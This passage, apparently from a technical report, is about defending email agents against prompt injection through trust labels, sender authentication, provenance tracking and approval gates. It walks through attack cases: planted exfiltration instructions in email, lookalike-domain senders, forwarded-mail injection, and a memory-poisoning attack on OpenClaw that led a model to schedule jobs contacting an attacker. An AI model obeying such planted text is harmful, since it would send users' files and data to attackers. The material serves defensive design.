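The trust requirement applies to the choice of file, but not necessarily to its contents. If the user asks the agent to forward a supplier's invoice, the file comes from outside the company, but the user chose it. It may still make sense for the application to scan the file for malware.

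A download link that works without a login is like an attachment, because anyone who gets the link can open the file. Willison notes that OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create these links. The application should give such a link the same list of permitted readers as the file and require the user to have chosen the file.

For an email such as the summary, these cases call for the following checks:

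| Part | Trust check | Secrecy check | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | trusted if the agent can write it from the request alone; otherwise the same as the body | every recipient may read everything it draws on | The recipient sees it first, and it seldom needs outside text. |
| Body text | any source, unless the user dictated the wording | every recipient may read everything it draws on | The task often needs outside text, and a label can't separate an honest summary from a manipulated one. |
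| Link or remote image | an address from the user or on an approved host | only public information may go to an unapproved host; a link that opens a private file needs that file's reader list | Opening it contacts a server, which may belong to an attacker. |
| Attachment | the user chose the file; its contents may come from any source | every recipient may read the file | The argument decides which file the agent sends. |

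## What the sender of an incoming message changes

PACT gives every incoming email its lowest trust label, whoever sent it. Most people, however, would send a colleague a file on request and ignore the same request from a stranger, and a user may expect an agent managing their inbox to do the same. An application can allow for this by basing an email's trust label on its sender. It then needs evidence of who the sender is and a rule for which tool-call arguments a colleague's email may determine.

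### Trusting mail from coworkers

The f-secure LLM system, an early design from September 2024, could already do this. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that chooses one step at a time, and the executor is ordinary software that runs each step. A security monitor lets the planner read only trusted results. In place of an untrusted result, the planner gets a reference that it can pass to a later step, much like a variable in FIDES.

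Data from outside the system is untrusted by default, but each user's configuration can mark outside sources as trusted. In the email test, the configuration marked coworkers at the user's company as trusted and all other senders as untrusted. When the agent searched the mailbox, the monitor labelled each email in the results according to its sender.

The user in this test asks the agent to read the emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns three emails:

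| Sender | Content | Label | Does the planner read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a coworker | the research budget is $724 | trusted | yes |
| a coworker | the marketing budget is $1,024 | trusted | yes |
| Mallory, an outsider | an instruction to send all budget information to Mallory | untrusted | no |

The planner learns that marketing is over the limit and never sees Mallory's instruction. If the monitor had put one label on the whole search result, it would have hidden all three emails, and the agent couldn't have decided whether to notify anyone. The agent also uses the sender's label to determine whose figures count. Without that label, Mallory could have triggered a false alarm by reporting a budget of $5,000.

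Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data can't affect which steps the planner chooses. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ are two sets of data that differ only in their untrusted parts. For any request q and any sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

The formula does not restrict trusted data. If the marketing email had contained a line asking for a copy of the budgets to be sent to an outside address, the planner would have read that line and might have complied. A user who marks coworkers as trusted is therefore vouching for every email they send.

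The budget task doesn't need that much trust. The user supplied the manager's address, so the coworkers' emails are needed only to check whether any budget exceeds $1,000. FIDES allows typed answers, so a quarantined model could read the two trusted emails and return a yes or no. The coworkers would then determine whether the notification is sent, but they couldn't change its recipient.

The budget task was a single case study. In a larger attack test on InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against f-secure. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result as untrusted in that test and as trusted in their tests of ordinary task completion, so neither set of results shows how often sender-based labels help or fail.

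### Lists of possible writers

Two trust levels treat all coworkers alike, although a user may want to let their manager reschedule a meeting without giving an intern the same power. Costa and colleagues describe a finer label, which lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the union of their lists. If W(v) is the set of possible writers of v, and v derives from v₁ to vₙ, then

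W(v) = W(v₁) ∪ … ∪ W(vₙ).

A summary of one email from Priya and one from Marco has the writer list {Priya, Marco}. Combining sources makes the writer list longer because any one writer could have planted something. It also makes the reader list shorter, since a reader needs permission for every source.

A developer could then set each argument's required trust as a list of acceptable writers. For a calendar event that Alex asks the agent to arrange with two colleagues, the conditions might be

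W(guests) ⊆ {Alex} and W(time) ⊆ {Alex, Priya, Marco}.

Either colleague could propose a time, but only Alex could decide who comes. The f-secure configuration in effect uses one list, containing the user and all their coworkers, for every decision. Costa and colleagues describe writer lists as an option but used the simpler trusted and untrusted labels in their AgentDojo tests.

The list names people who *could* have written the data. A company wiki page that 300 employees can edit has 300 possible writers, even if one person wrote all of it. An email has one sender, but the sender may have pasted in text from someone else, and the application may have no way of knowing. The application also needs evidence that the email came from the person named as its sender.

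### What email authentication establishes

The sending program fills in an email's "From" line, so anyone can enter priya@company.com there. Receiving mail servers use three standards to check the domain, which is the part after the @ sign:

- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the server that delivered the message is one that the domain's owner has authorized.
- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a cryptographic signature that a domain has added to the message.
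- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) checks that the domain which passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line.

The DMARC check is necessary because a message could carry a valid signature from evil.com and still display priya@company.com as the sender. The current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets a domain's owner require an identical domain or accept a related one, so that a signature from mail.company.com can count for company.com.

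According to Herr and Levine, a pass indicates only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain in that message. It doesn't imply that the message is safe. They exclude display names, lookalike domains, the message's content and the identity of anything smaller than a domain. For an agent, this leaves several gaps:

- *Who typed the message.* Someone who has stolen Priya's password can send mail through the company's own server, and it will pass.
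- *Which employee sent it.* DMARC doesn't check the part before the @ sign. The company's mail server has to prevent Marco from sending mail as Priya.
- *Whether the domain is the right one.* An attacker can register a domain that looks like company.com, set up all three standards for it and pass every check.
- *Who wrote each passage.* A signature on a forwarded email shows which domain signed the message, and doesn't identify the author of the text inside it.

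When a message from priya@company.com passes the sender check, its writer list should strictly include everyone who can send mail from company.com. That may include outside firms, since a domain's owner can authorize others to send mail on its behalf. To shorten the list to {Priya}, the application has to rely on the company's passwords and its mail server's rules.

Failed checks are also ambiguous. Herr and Levine point out that some authorized messages fail, and that receiving servers don't have to reject messages that fail. An application can't assume that an email in the inbox has passed, so it should read the result that the user's own mail server recorded and give the lowest label to any email without a pass. The agent will then distrust some genuine mail from colleagues, such as messages that a mailing list altered.

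### Who controls each part of an email

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, offer a test of which parts of a screen an agent may trust. Their system, SA-CUA, is for agents that work through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. They call a part of a page user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays, and operator-controlled otherwise. The time shown on a forum post is user-generated, even though the site writes it, because the poster chose when to post. The word "created" in front of it is operator-controlled.

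If the user's mail service counts as the operator, almost everything in an email is user-generated:

| Part | Who can influence it | What a DMARC pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | the sender, who can enter any name | nothing |
| Address, after the @ | the sender, but only an authorized one can use the domain and pass | the domain's owner authorized its use |
| Address, before the @ | the sender, within the limits set by their mail service | nothing directly |
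| Reply-to address | the sender | nothing |
| Subject and body | the sender, and the author of any text the sender pasted | nothing about who wrote them |
| Quoted thread | the original authors, and the sender, who can edit the quotation | nothing about the original authors |
| Time of arrival | the user's mail server records it, but the sender chooses when to send | nothing |

Mail programs send replies to a message's reply-to address, which can differ from the address in the "From" line, the only line that DMARC evaluates. If Alex asks the agent to reply to Priya, the application should check the address that the reply will go to.

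Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses and that some system-generated timestamps are tamper-proof. FIDES can label each field of a tool result separately, so its planner could read a verified address and arrival time while the body stays hidden in a variable.

An unforgeable timestamp can still mislead an agent. In one test by Seip and colleagues, the user asks the agent to give a teammate, Alice Kim, access to a software project. Two accounts with the display name "Alice Kim" have requested access, and the newer request comes from the attacker. An agent that follows the latest request will choose the wrong account, although both timestamps are accurate. SA-CUA lets its planner read dates and times because they are too restricted in form to contain an instruction, but that doesn't make them a good basis for choosing between requests.

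The sender's address is more useful if the application can compare it with a list of contacts. Seip and colleagues assume that the user has approved such a list in advance. In their email tests, a colleague named Lisa Wong is supposed to receive a confidential sales report, and the attacker writes from a Gmail account in her name or from a misspelled version of the company's domain. Either address could pass DMARC, but neither is on the approved list.

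Newer models can still make this mistake. In a test of ten hard tasks, the attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in two, both times because the model sent the report to a lookalike sender. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the attack's success rate against either model.

### "Send the contract to this new address"

Suppose Alex asks his agent to deal with the open requests in his inbox. One is from Priya: "Please send the contract to dana@client-legal.com. Dana's old address no longer works." The email passes DMARC, and Priya's address is in Alex's contacts, but Dana's new address isn't.

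The designs discussed so far handle the new address differently:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| f-secure, with coworkers trusted | The planner reads the address and can send the contract there. |
| Writer lists | The application sends the contract if the recipient argument accepts Priya as a writer, and otherwise blocks the call. |
| PACT's defaults | PACT blocks the call unless Alex confirms it, because the address came from an email. |
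| SA-CUA | The agent can't verify the address against the contact book, so it doesn't send the contract. |

An application that sends the contract immediately treats Priya as an authority, letting her email alone determine who receives Alex's files. If she wrote the email and the address is correct, Alex saves some time. If someone else is using her account, the contract goes to a stranger. Both emails would have the same sender, DMARC result and label, so a stricter check of the sender wouldn't help. Priya might also have no say over this contract, in which case the address is a trusted-but-unauthorized value even though she gave it in good faith.

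The alternative is to treat the email as a report, sent from Priya's account, that Dana has a new address. The agent can use that address to draft its own email, but Alex has to confirm the recipient. The approval request can show him the old address, the new one and the email that proposed the change. He should check with Priya or Dana by phone, because a thief who controls Priya's mailbox would also answer any email sent to it.

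Seip and colleagues make a similar distinction between endorsing a sender and endorsing what the sender wrote. If the user asks for an email from Lisa Wong, the agent must be able to confirm that it has found one, but this needn't raise the label of the email's content. In another of their tests, the user tells the agent to ask a colleague, Mike Chen, how to set up a text editor. Chen's chat messages contain the attacker's instruction. The user chose him as a source, but that doesn't make it safe for the agent to run whatever command he suggests.

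SA-CUA can raise the label of a value such as an address without asking the user. A component that hasn't seen the proposed value works out the expected one from trusted sources, such as the contact book, and ordinary code then compares the two. Text in the email can make this comparison fail but can't make the attacker's address pass. The method works well for an address the user already has, but a new address has no trusted record to match. Because SA-CUA never asks the user to approve a value, Alex would then have to send the contract himself.

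Labelling Priya's email as trusted can also weaken the protection of secrets. Microsoft's Teams policy skips the check on whether a recipient may read the content when the context is trusted. If a developer applied that policy to email, someone who had broken into Priya's account could choose who receives the contract and avoid the check on whether that recipient may read it.

A developer doesn't have to give a colleague's email the same weight in every decision:

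| Decision | What a verified colleague's email could settle |
|---|---|
| Facts in a summary or report | It can supply them, ideally with the colleague's name attached. |
| Whether to send a notification that the user described in advance | It can settle this, as in the budget task. |
| The time of a meeting with guests the user chose | It can settle this if the user can easily undo the change. |
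| Which existing contact receives a file | It can propose one, if the contact may read the file. The user confirms if the file is sensitive. |
| A new outside address, a bank account or a command to run | It can only make a proposal, which the user confirms. |

### Fewer blocked tasks, more ways in

The main argument for sender-based trust is that agents can do little office work if they distrust all mail. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so they distrusted every email body, whoever sent it. With that labelling, the policy check cut the number of office tasks the basic planner could complete by about half. Trusting verified colleagues would presumably recover some of these tasks, but the tests don't show how many.

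SA-CUA also reduces the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. With the Qwen3.8-27B model, the agent completed about 50% of 99 such tasks across ten simulated websites, including an email site, compared with 91% for an unprotected agent. Seip and colleagues explain that several of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information that it can't verify. Only some of that information comes in messages, so sender-based labels could close only part of the gap.

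Fewer blocked tasks would also mean fewer approval requests, and users might look more carefully at the ones that remained. But each trusted sender is another account an attacker could use. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being under an attacker's control in a given month, independently of the others. With five trusted contacts, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 0.5%. If the application trusts all 2,000 employees of a company, the chance is about 86%. Short lists of named contacts are much safer than a rule that trusts the whole company.

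An insider can attack from their own account. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the sales figures yet, could email Alex an instruction for the agent to send him the figures. Authentication would correctly identify Marco as the sender, and if all coworkers are labeled as trusted, his email would be too. A reader list could still stop the agent, provided the application also checks it in trusted contexts.

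The published guarantees don't cover these attacks. Wu and colleagues treat any source that the user trusts as honest, and Seip and colleagues exclude attacks that take over a trusted source.

Forwarded mail can cause harm even if every colleague is honest and every account is secure. A supplier sends Priya an email with a planted instruction, and she forwards it to Alex with the note "Can you deal with this?" A sender-based label marks the whole message as trusted, including the supplier's text. When f-secure itself appends an untrusted file to a trusted one, it labels the result untrusted. But Priya combined the texts in her own mail program, so Alex's application receives a single message from Priya, with no record that part of it came from the supplier. The same can happen if Priya's agent wrote the message after reading the supplier's email.

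An application can reduce this risk by giving quoted threads, forwarded sections and attachments the lowest label, whoever sent them. If the original email is also in Alex's mailbox, the application can compare the quotation with it and give any matching text the original sender's label. These steps don't help with text that Priya pasted into her email without marking it as a quotation, because the application would treat it as her own words.

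## Text written by the agent, and the name it is sent under

When Alex tells his agent to "let my boss know I'll be late, and apologize", the agent writes the email itself instead of copying text from Alex or another source. To label the body, the application has to decide how far it trusts the model as an author. It may also have to consider which account sends the email, since the message can go out under Alex's name or openly under the agent's.

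### Why the agent ranks below the user

One reason to distrust the model's text is that any sentence in it may reflect an untrusted page or message the model has read. The context label already covers this reason.

A model also makes mistakes when everything it has read is trusted. It can pick the legal team's address from the company directory instead of the manager's, as in the example from Ameur and colleagues. If the directory has no entry for the manager, the model may guess an address from the pattern of the others, and that address may belong to someone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists such errors as a risk, giving the example of a model that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop".

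A trust label depends on who could have influenced a value, and the model influences every word it writes. The application can therefore count the model as one more source, with a label of its own. Let τ_agent be that label and v₁ to vₙ everything the model read before it wrote a text t. Taking the lowest label among the sources, as usual, gives

τ(t) = min(τ_agent, τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ)).

So τ_agent is the highest trust label the model's text can get. If the model has read only Alex's request, its text gets the label τ_agent instead of "user". If it has read a web page, the text gets the page's lower label.

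None of PACT's four levels (trusted constant, user, tool output and external) is for text the agent writes. If the agent writes the apology from Alex's request alone, PACT's rule for combining sources labels it "user", the same label as text Alex typed. By default this has no effect, because PACT accepts a message body from any source. It would matter to a developer who wanted some messages to contain only the user's own words.

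A developer who adds a level for the agent has to choose its position. Suppose the required trust for recipients is "tool output", so that the agent can use addresses from the company directory. If the agent ranked above tool output, the application would also accept an address that the model had made up. If the agent ranks below tool output, the application accepts the copied address and rejects the invented one. With that order, the labels would be:

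| Text | PACT's four levels | With an agent level below tool output |
|---|---|---|
| "Please come to the office", which Alex dictated | user | user |
| An apology the agent wrote from Alex's request | user | agent |
| A sentence the agent wrote about a sales figure from an internal tool | tool output | agent |
| A summary of evil.com | external | external |

The dictated message keeps the label "user" because the application can check that the agent copied it exactly. The summary stays "external" in both columns because that label is already below the ceiling. In an appendix, though, Fan and colleagues allow a summarized web value to carry the label "tool output", as with web text that an internal tool has reformatted. PACT would then detect the web source only if the argument's contract forbids web sources.

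One objection to the ceiling is that it mixes tampering, which trust labels were designed to limit, with the model's own mistakes, such as guessing an address. A developer who cares only about attackers could set τ_agent equal to "user" and catch mistakes another way, such as by comparing each value with the user's request. That works for a recipient, which has a right answer, but not for a message that is supposed to be in the user's own words. The application has no correct version of that message to compare with, but the ceiling at least records that the user didn't write it.

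### Whether the model should obey its own messages

Agents often write plans and notes that they read again later. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions a model may find in a conversation. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and guidelines that context can override. Earlier assistant messages, tool results and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority, as when a user asks the agent to follow the steps in a file. If an agent has read evil.com and written "next, send the summary to attacker@evil.com" in its plan, that line has no authority.

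This ranking comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the ranking, so it probably still applies. According to the same notes, the October version also clarified that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if the model judges that this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

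OpenAI's ranking determines which instructions a model should follow, whereas a trust label limits where a piece of text may go. A summary of a web page has no authority over the agent, but the agent can still send it. Whether a model follows the ranking also depends on its training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document. Developers who want a guarantee still need a check outside the model.

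The application also cannot determine a text's label from its role in the conversation. Developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and they also use the "user" role for any other data they want the model to see. If an application labelled everything in a user message as the user's words, it would give that label to a web page that the developer's code had pasted there.

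### How untrusted text comes to look trusted

Laundering is any step that makes untrusted text appear to come from the agent or the user. Paraphrasing is the simplest way to do this. If the model rewords a sentence from evil.com, a system that traces sources by matching text may miss the connection because the new wording isn't on the page.

An agent's memory can have the same effect over a longer period. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, examine agents that run continuously on a user's computer and combine messaging, long-term memory and a scheduler. One of their attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent of this kind, works like this:

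1. The attacker sends an email with a tip about a "daily health-check" for the computer. The email includes a web address that the attacker controls.
2. The agent summarizes the email in a memory note and keeps the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address.

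OpenClaw treats the scheduled job as the owner's because the owner asked for it. The owner can see that the agent is creating the job but can't tell that the address in it came from an attacker. Once the job is created, the scheduler runs it without the agent, and the attacker doesn't have to send anything more.

Maloyan and Namiot's defence records every source that contributed to each note, file and message. A source is a combination of a channel, a person and a device. Trust attaches to the person and device, because even a private channel can carry messages from contacts the owner doesn't trust. When the model writes a tool call, the text of the call inherits the sources of everything the model has read in the session, so the model can't remove a source by rephrasing it. If Π(a) is the set of sources behind an action a, and T is the set of sources the owner trusts, the application allows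 the action only if

Π(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action.

In the health-check attack, the memory note still lists the email's sender as a source, so the application blocks the job.

This design sets no limit on how trusted the agent's own text can be. Text that the model wrote from trusted sources counts as trusted, so an address the model invented would pass. The design also checks each call as a whole, so an agent that had read evil.com would need approval to email the summary.

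Maloyan and Namiot specify this defence but leave measuring how many attacks it stops and how much legitimate work it blocks to a later study. They prove that it works under seven assumptions, including that every read and write passes through the tracking code. Their software passes 42 tests, and their trial integration covers five of the ten points where the full design must intervene.

They did test the attack itself, giving an unnamed model the memory note, wrapped in OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content, along with the owner's request. The model created a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials, and in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a warning in the model's input is a poor substitute for a check outside the model.

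A sent-mail folder can also make untrusted text look as if the user wrote it. Suppose the agent uses Alex's account to email his boss a summary of evil.com, and the summary includes a false payment deadline from the page. The mail server saves a copy with Alex's address in the "From" line. A week later, Alex asks the agent to draft a note to the finance team based on what he told his boss. The agent searches the folder and finds the deadline in the saved email. If the application labels emails by their sender, it will label the attacker's claim "user". Checking for forgery doesn't help, because the email did come from Alex's account. His boss's agent could make the same mistake with the copy his boss received.

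To prevent this, the application could save the body's original label and sources with every message the agent sends, and restore them when the agent finds the message again. It would have no such record for mail that another program sent from the same account. If Alex uses several agents, the application shouldn't treat his sent folder as proof that he wrote what is in it.

### When a claim comes back as a tool result

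Laundering might also affect the model directly. A guess the agent saved on Monday may come back on Friday as a database record, with an ID and a timestamp, and look like something the agent had checked. Bronder (2026) used this scenario to motivate three experiments on Claude Opus 5 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, though none tested a real memory system.

In each trial, the model had to give the color code assigned to an item, or abstain if the conversation didn't give enough basis for an answer. Bronder planted a wrong code in one of the messages and counted how often the model repeated it. The first two studies compared a tool result with an earlier assistant message. In the third, the user announced two records in the first message and told the model to inspect both. Both records were in the final user message, one as a tool result and the other as ordinary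 text.

| Where the wrong code appeared | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | not tested | not tested |
| Earlier assistant message | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | not tested |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | not tested | not tested |
| Announced ordinary text | not tested | not tested | 60 of 60 |

The first two studies seem to show that the model gives more weight to a tool result than to the assistant's own earlier statement. The third casts doubt on this, because ordinary text worked at least as well once the user had told the model to look at it. The earlier difference may have come from the instruction to retrieve a record, or from the record's position in the conversation. The figure for tool results also fell by half between two runs four days apart. The studies used one model and one artificial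 task, so they can't establish how much weight models give to tool results in general.

Marking the record "unchecked" didn't reduce the number of wrong answers, and the model used a correct record less often with the mark (3 of 12 trials) than without it (11 of 12). This comparison was exploratory, and the marked version differed in several other ways. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code, and the model used it and answered correctly in all 144 trials. If an agent finds an address in its own notes, looking it up again in the directory is probably safer than relying on a warning attached to the note.

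### Messages from other agents

A main agent often gives part of a job to a second one, called a sub-agent, so a model writes the sub-agent's instructions. *Innocent until combined*, by Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, describes how Omnigent, the software company Databricks' system for controlling agents, can handle such instructions. It recommends classifying them as untrusted, like any other content that an agent reads. A person sets these classes in advance. If the agent could change them, a prompt injection might cause it to reclassify private data as public.

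Omnigent's example policy blocks outgoing messages once a session has involved both untrusted content and private data. A sub-agent meets the first condition as soon as it gets its instructions. If it then reads anything private, it can't send email for the rest of the session.

"Untrusted" is a safe assumption when the receiving application can't check what the other agent has read. But it blocks legitimate work, just as a single context label does. Suppose Alex asks his main agent to send the Q3 summary to manager@company.com, and the main agent passes his exact request to a sub-agent. The sub-agent reads the private summary, and Omnigent then blocks the email that Alex asked for.

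If one application runs both agents, it can avoid this by passing the labels along with the message. The manager's address would keep the label "user", while anything the main agent wrote would get the agent's label or a lower one. This doesn't work when the message comes from another company's agent, because the receiving application can't verify labels that someone else assigned. In that case, it should treat the whole message as untrusted.

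The same policy puts no condition on the wording of an email. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a support agent reads a customer's ticket and replies with a password-reset link. Omnigent allows the reply because the agent has read no private data, although it has just read text that anyone could have written. A sentence planted in that text could reach the customer in an email from the company.

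### Sending as the user or on the user's behalf

Email has had a way to separate the author of a message from whoever sends it since long before AI agents. In RFC 5322, the internet standard for the format of email, the "From" line gives the author, meaning the person or system responsible for writing the message. The "Sender" line gives whoever actually transmitted it, if that is someone else. The standard's example is a secretary who sends a message for another person. For an agent, the two lines might be:

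```
From: Alex <alex@company.com>
Sender: Alex's assistant <assistant@company.com>
```

The standard also advises against putting an address that doesn't belong to an author in the "From" line. If Alex dictated the message, the lines above are correct. If the agent wrote the message and Alex never read it, the agent's address arguably belongs in the "From" line. If he read the draft and approved it, he has accepted responsibility for the wording, so his name is reasonable there.

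Microsoft's Exchange mail server offers a similar choice through two permissions. Someone with "Send As" permission for Alex's mailbox can send mail that appears to come from Alex. With "Send on Behalf", the recipient sees both names, as in "Alex's assistant on behalf of Alex".

Before an agent can send anything, it also needs access to the mail service, usually through a token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission. RFC 8693, a standard for exchanging such tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from Alex. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both:

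```json
{
  "sub": "alex@company.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant@company.com" }
}
```

The first line identifies the person whose rights the agent is using, and `act` identifies the acting agent. If the agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the token can list both agents. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on Alex and the current agent, so earlier agents are listed only for information.

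| Where the identity appears | Only Alex is visible | The agent is visible too |
|---|---|---|
| Email header | "From" names Alex | "From" names Alex and "Sender" names the agent |
| Exchange permission | Send As | Send on Behalf |
| Access token | impersonation | delegation |

These settings are separate. A mail service can accept a delegation token, record the agent's name in its logs and still send an email that shows only Alex's name. A developer who wants the boss to know that an agent sent the message has to check what the boss will see. Not all mail programs display the "Sender" line, so giving the agent its own account is clearer, though none of these settings shows who wrote the body.

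### Whether the account should change what the body needs

A developer could require Alex to write or approve the text of any email sent as him, and set a looser requirement for email sent openly as his agent. One reason is that a supplier who gets an email from Alex agreeing to a price may reasonably take it as his decision. If the same email came from "Alex's assistant", the supplier would have a reason to ask whether Alex had agreed.

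The sending account also affects how applications label the text later. A message sent as Alex goes into his sent folder under his name, and a colleague's agent may label it as coming from a trusted coworker. If the agent uses its own account, both applications can identify the message as written by an agent and give it a lower trust label. This argument doesn't depend on how people react to the agent's name.

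The main argument against the distinction is that recipients may act on either message. Adding a line that identifies the agent doesn't correct the false claim that the company will lose its current price this week. Alex's boss may still follow the link, especially if the agent's summaries are usually right.

There is a little evidence on how readers respond to such labels. In *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, Diamond (2024) asked 26 people to rate 18 short messages, some labelled as written with AI help. The label made no statistically significant difference to ratings of tone, clarity or how well the writer conveyed their intent. The group was small and mostly science and engineering students, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Diamond also cites earlier work in which people trusted an email less the more AI involvement it disclosed. Lower trust might make a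 recipient check a claim before acting on it, but Diamond didn't test what people did after reading.

A strict rule for Alex's own account would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent write his email, because he would have to dictate or approve every polite reply. A looser rule for the agent's account could make an attack easier. If planted text can cause the model to send a message from its own account instead of Alex's, the stricter rule no longer applies.

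The sending account must therefore be an authority-bearing argument. The application should take it from the user's choice or the developer's settings, and the model shouldn't be able to change it. PACT's defaults already treat accounts as targets, which must come from the user or a more trusted source.

On balance, it makes sense to vary the requirement for the message body according to the sending account, because the account determines whose statement the message appears to be and how other applications will label it. The checks on recipients, readers, links and attachments should stay the same, because an email from the agent's account can still go to the wrong person, leak a secret or contain a link to a fake login page.

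With an agent level below tool output, a developer could set the body's required trust to "user" for messages sent as Alex, "agent" for messages that show both names, and "external" for messages from the agent's own account. The table is only an illustration of how this would work and doesn't describe an existing system:

| Origin of the body | Label | Sent as Alex | Sent by the agent on behalf of Alex | Sent from the agent's own account |
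|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex typed or dictated it | user | send | send | send |
| The agent wrote it from Alex's request alone | agent | Alex approves the text | send | send |
| The agent wrote it from internal records | agent | Alex approves the text | send | send |
| The agent summarized a web page | external | Alex approves the text | Alex approves the text | send, naming the page |
| Another company's agent wrote it | external | Alex approves the text | Alex approves the text | send, naming the other agent |

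The agent could email the summary of evil.com to the boss from its own account without interrupting Alex. If Alex wanted the email to come from him, he would have to read it first. For messages that could commit him to something, such as agreeing to a price, a developer might require approval in every column, because a supplier could rely on the agent's word as well as Alex's.

No published system appears to make the required trust depend on the sending account. PACT sets it for each argument of a tool, whichever account the email is sent from. A developer could make it depend on the account by defining one tool for sending as the user and another for sending as the agent, each with its own contract. CaMeL's policies can read all the arguments of a call, so they could also include a rule about the account. Maloyan and Namiot come closest, with a record of each action that includes the person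 and device under whose identity it will run. An approval counts only if it comes from a matching trusted source, so the identity determines who can approve the action but not how much trust the text needs.

### Approval as endorsement

When Alex approves a draft the agent wrote, he raises the label of its text only so that the application may send it as his. He hasn't verified every claim in the text or made the web page behind it trustworthy. The application should keep the original sources on record, as PACT does when it grants an exception. Otherwise, approval would launder the text, because the agent could later find it in Alex's sent folder and treat a sentence from the page as his instruction.

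An approval should also cover only the draft Alex saw, not any changes the agent makes afterwards. To enforce this, IntentFlow computes a hash from the tool's name and arguments. The hash is a short code that changes if either of them changes. IntentFlow computes it again just before running the tool and refuses the call if the two hashes don't match.

Maloyan and Namiot use a stricter version. Their hash also covers the target, the identity the action runs under, and everything the model had read when it wrote the call. If the agent reads another email before sending an approved draft, the hash changes and Alex has to approve the draft again. Each approval expires after a set time and works only once, so the agent can't use one approval to send the same message repeatedly.

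The approval must also reach the application by a route that the model can't use. An attacker can write in a web page that the user has already agreed, and a model may repeat the claim. Maloyan and Namiot require approvals to come from a separate, secured device and the application to verify who issued them. A button outside the conversation would be less secure than a separate device, but the model still couldn't press it by writing text.

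For an email, Alex needs to see the following before he decides:

- the complete text, with any sentence that draws on an outside source marked,
- the full address of every recipient, since a display name can belong to anyone,
- the account, and the name that recipients will see,
- the name of each attachment and the real destination of each link,
- the sources behind the text, especially any that he hasn't used before.

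The owner in the health-check attack could see the name of the tool but not where the address had come from. An approval request that read "this address comes from an email by an unknown sender" would have given the owner a reason to refuse. But showing everything makes requests longer, and Maloyan and Namiot expect some people to overlook a harmful detail in a long request. They plan to measure how often this happens.

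People also get used to approving. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience and commented less on individual lines. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, flooding a simulated approver with requests got harmful ones approved. Neither study measured whether people notice a false sentence in an email draft, but someone who approves 40 drafts a day is unlikely to read the last one as carefully as the first.

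Under the strict column of the table, Alex would get many such requests, since he would have to approve every message the agent wrote in his name. He could avoid most of them by letting the agent send routine mail from its own account and using his name only for messages he wants to read first. If he edits a draft, the application can label the sentences he typed as his own words. The rest would still be the agent's text, which he has approved for sending once.

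## How roles and labels are assigned, and how often they are wrong

To send the summary of evil.com and block the hijacked version, an application needs two facts: the argument's role (`recipient` determines where the email goes) and the value's provenance (boss@company.com came from the user). In the tests where PACT and IntentFlow did best, the researchers supplied some or all of this information. In ordinary use, a developer or a program has to determine it, and either can get it wrong.

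### Declaring roles or inferring them

A tool's developer can declare the role of each argument in a table that comes with the tool. Ameur and colleagues used such a table for the four tools in all their experiments. Declared roles are likely to be right because the developer knows what the tool does with each value, but someone has to write the table.

For tools without a table, PACT drafts a contract from the argument names, data types and descriptions. Its rules assign the target role to arguments whose names suggest a destination, such as `attendees` or `endpoint`, and the credential role to arguments with names such as `token`. If a name is ambiguous, PACT assigns a strict role unless the description makes the purpose clear.

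Fan and colleagues tested this on 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and PACT got 87.1% of the roles right. Ameur and colleagues tested their own inference method on 150 arguments from six third-party connectors and got a macro F1 of 72%. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the roles, so a rare role counts as much as a common one.

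The two figures aren't comparable, because the teams used different tools, roles and measures. Ameur and colleagues also report that their method missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments, which is a more useful number for security. IntentFlow's attack results don't reflect these misses, because the team declared the roles in those tests.

### Why a missed recipient is worse

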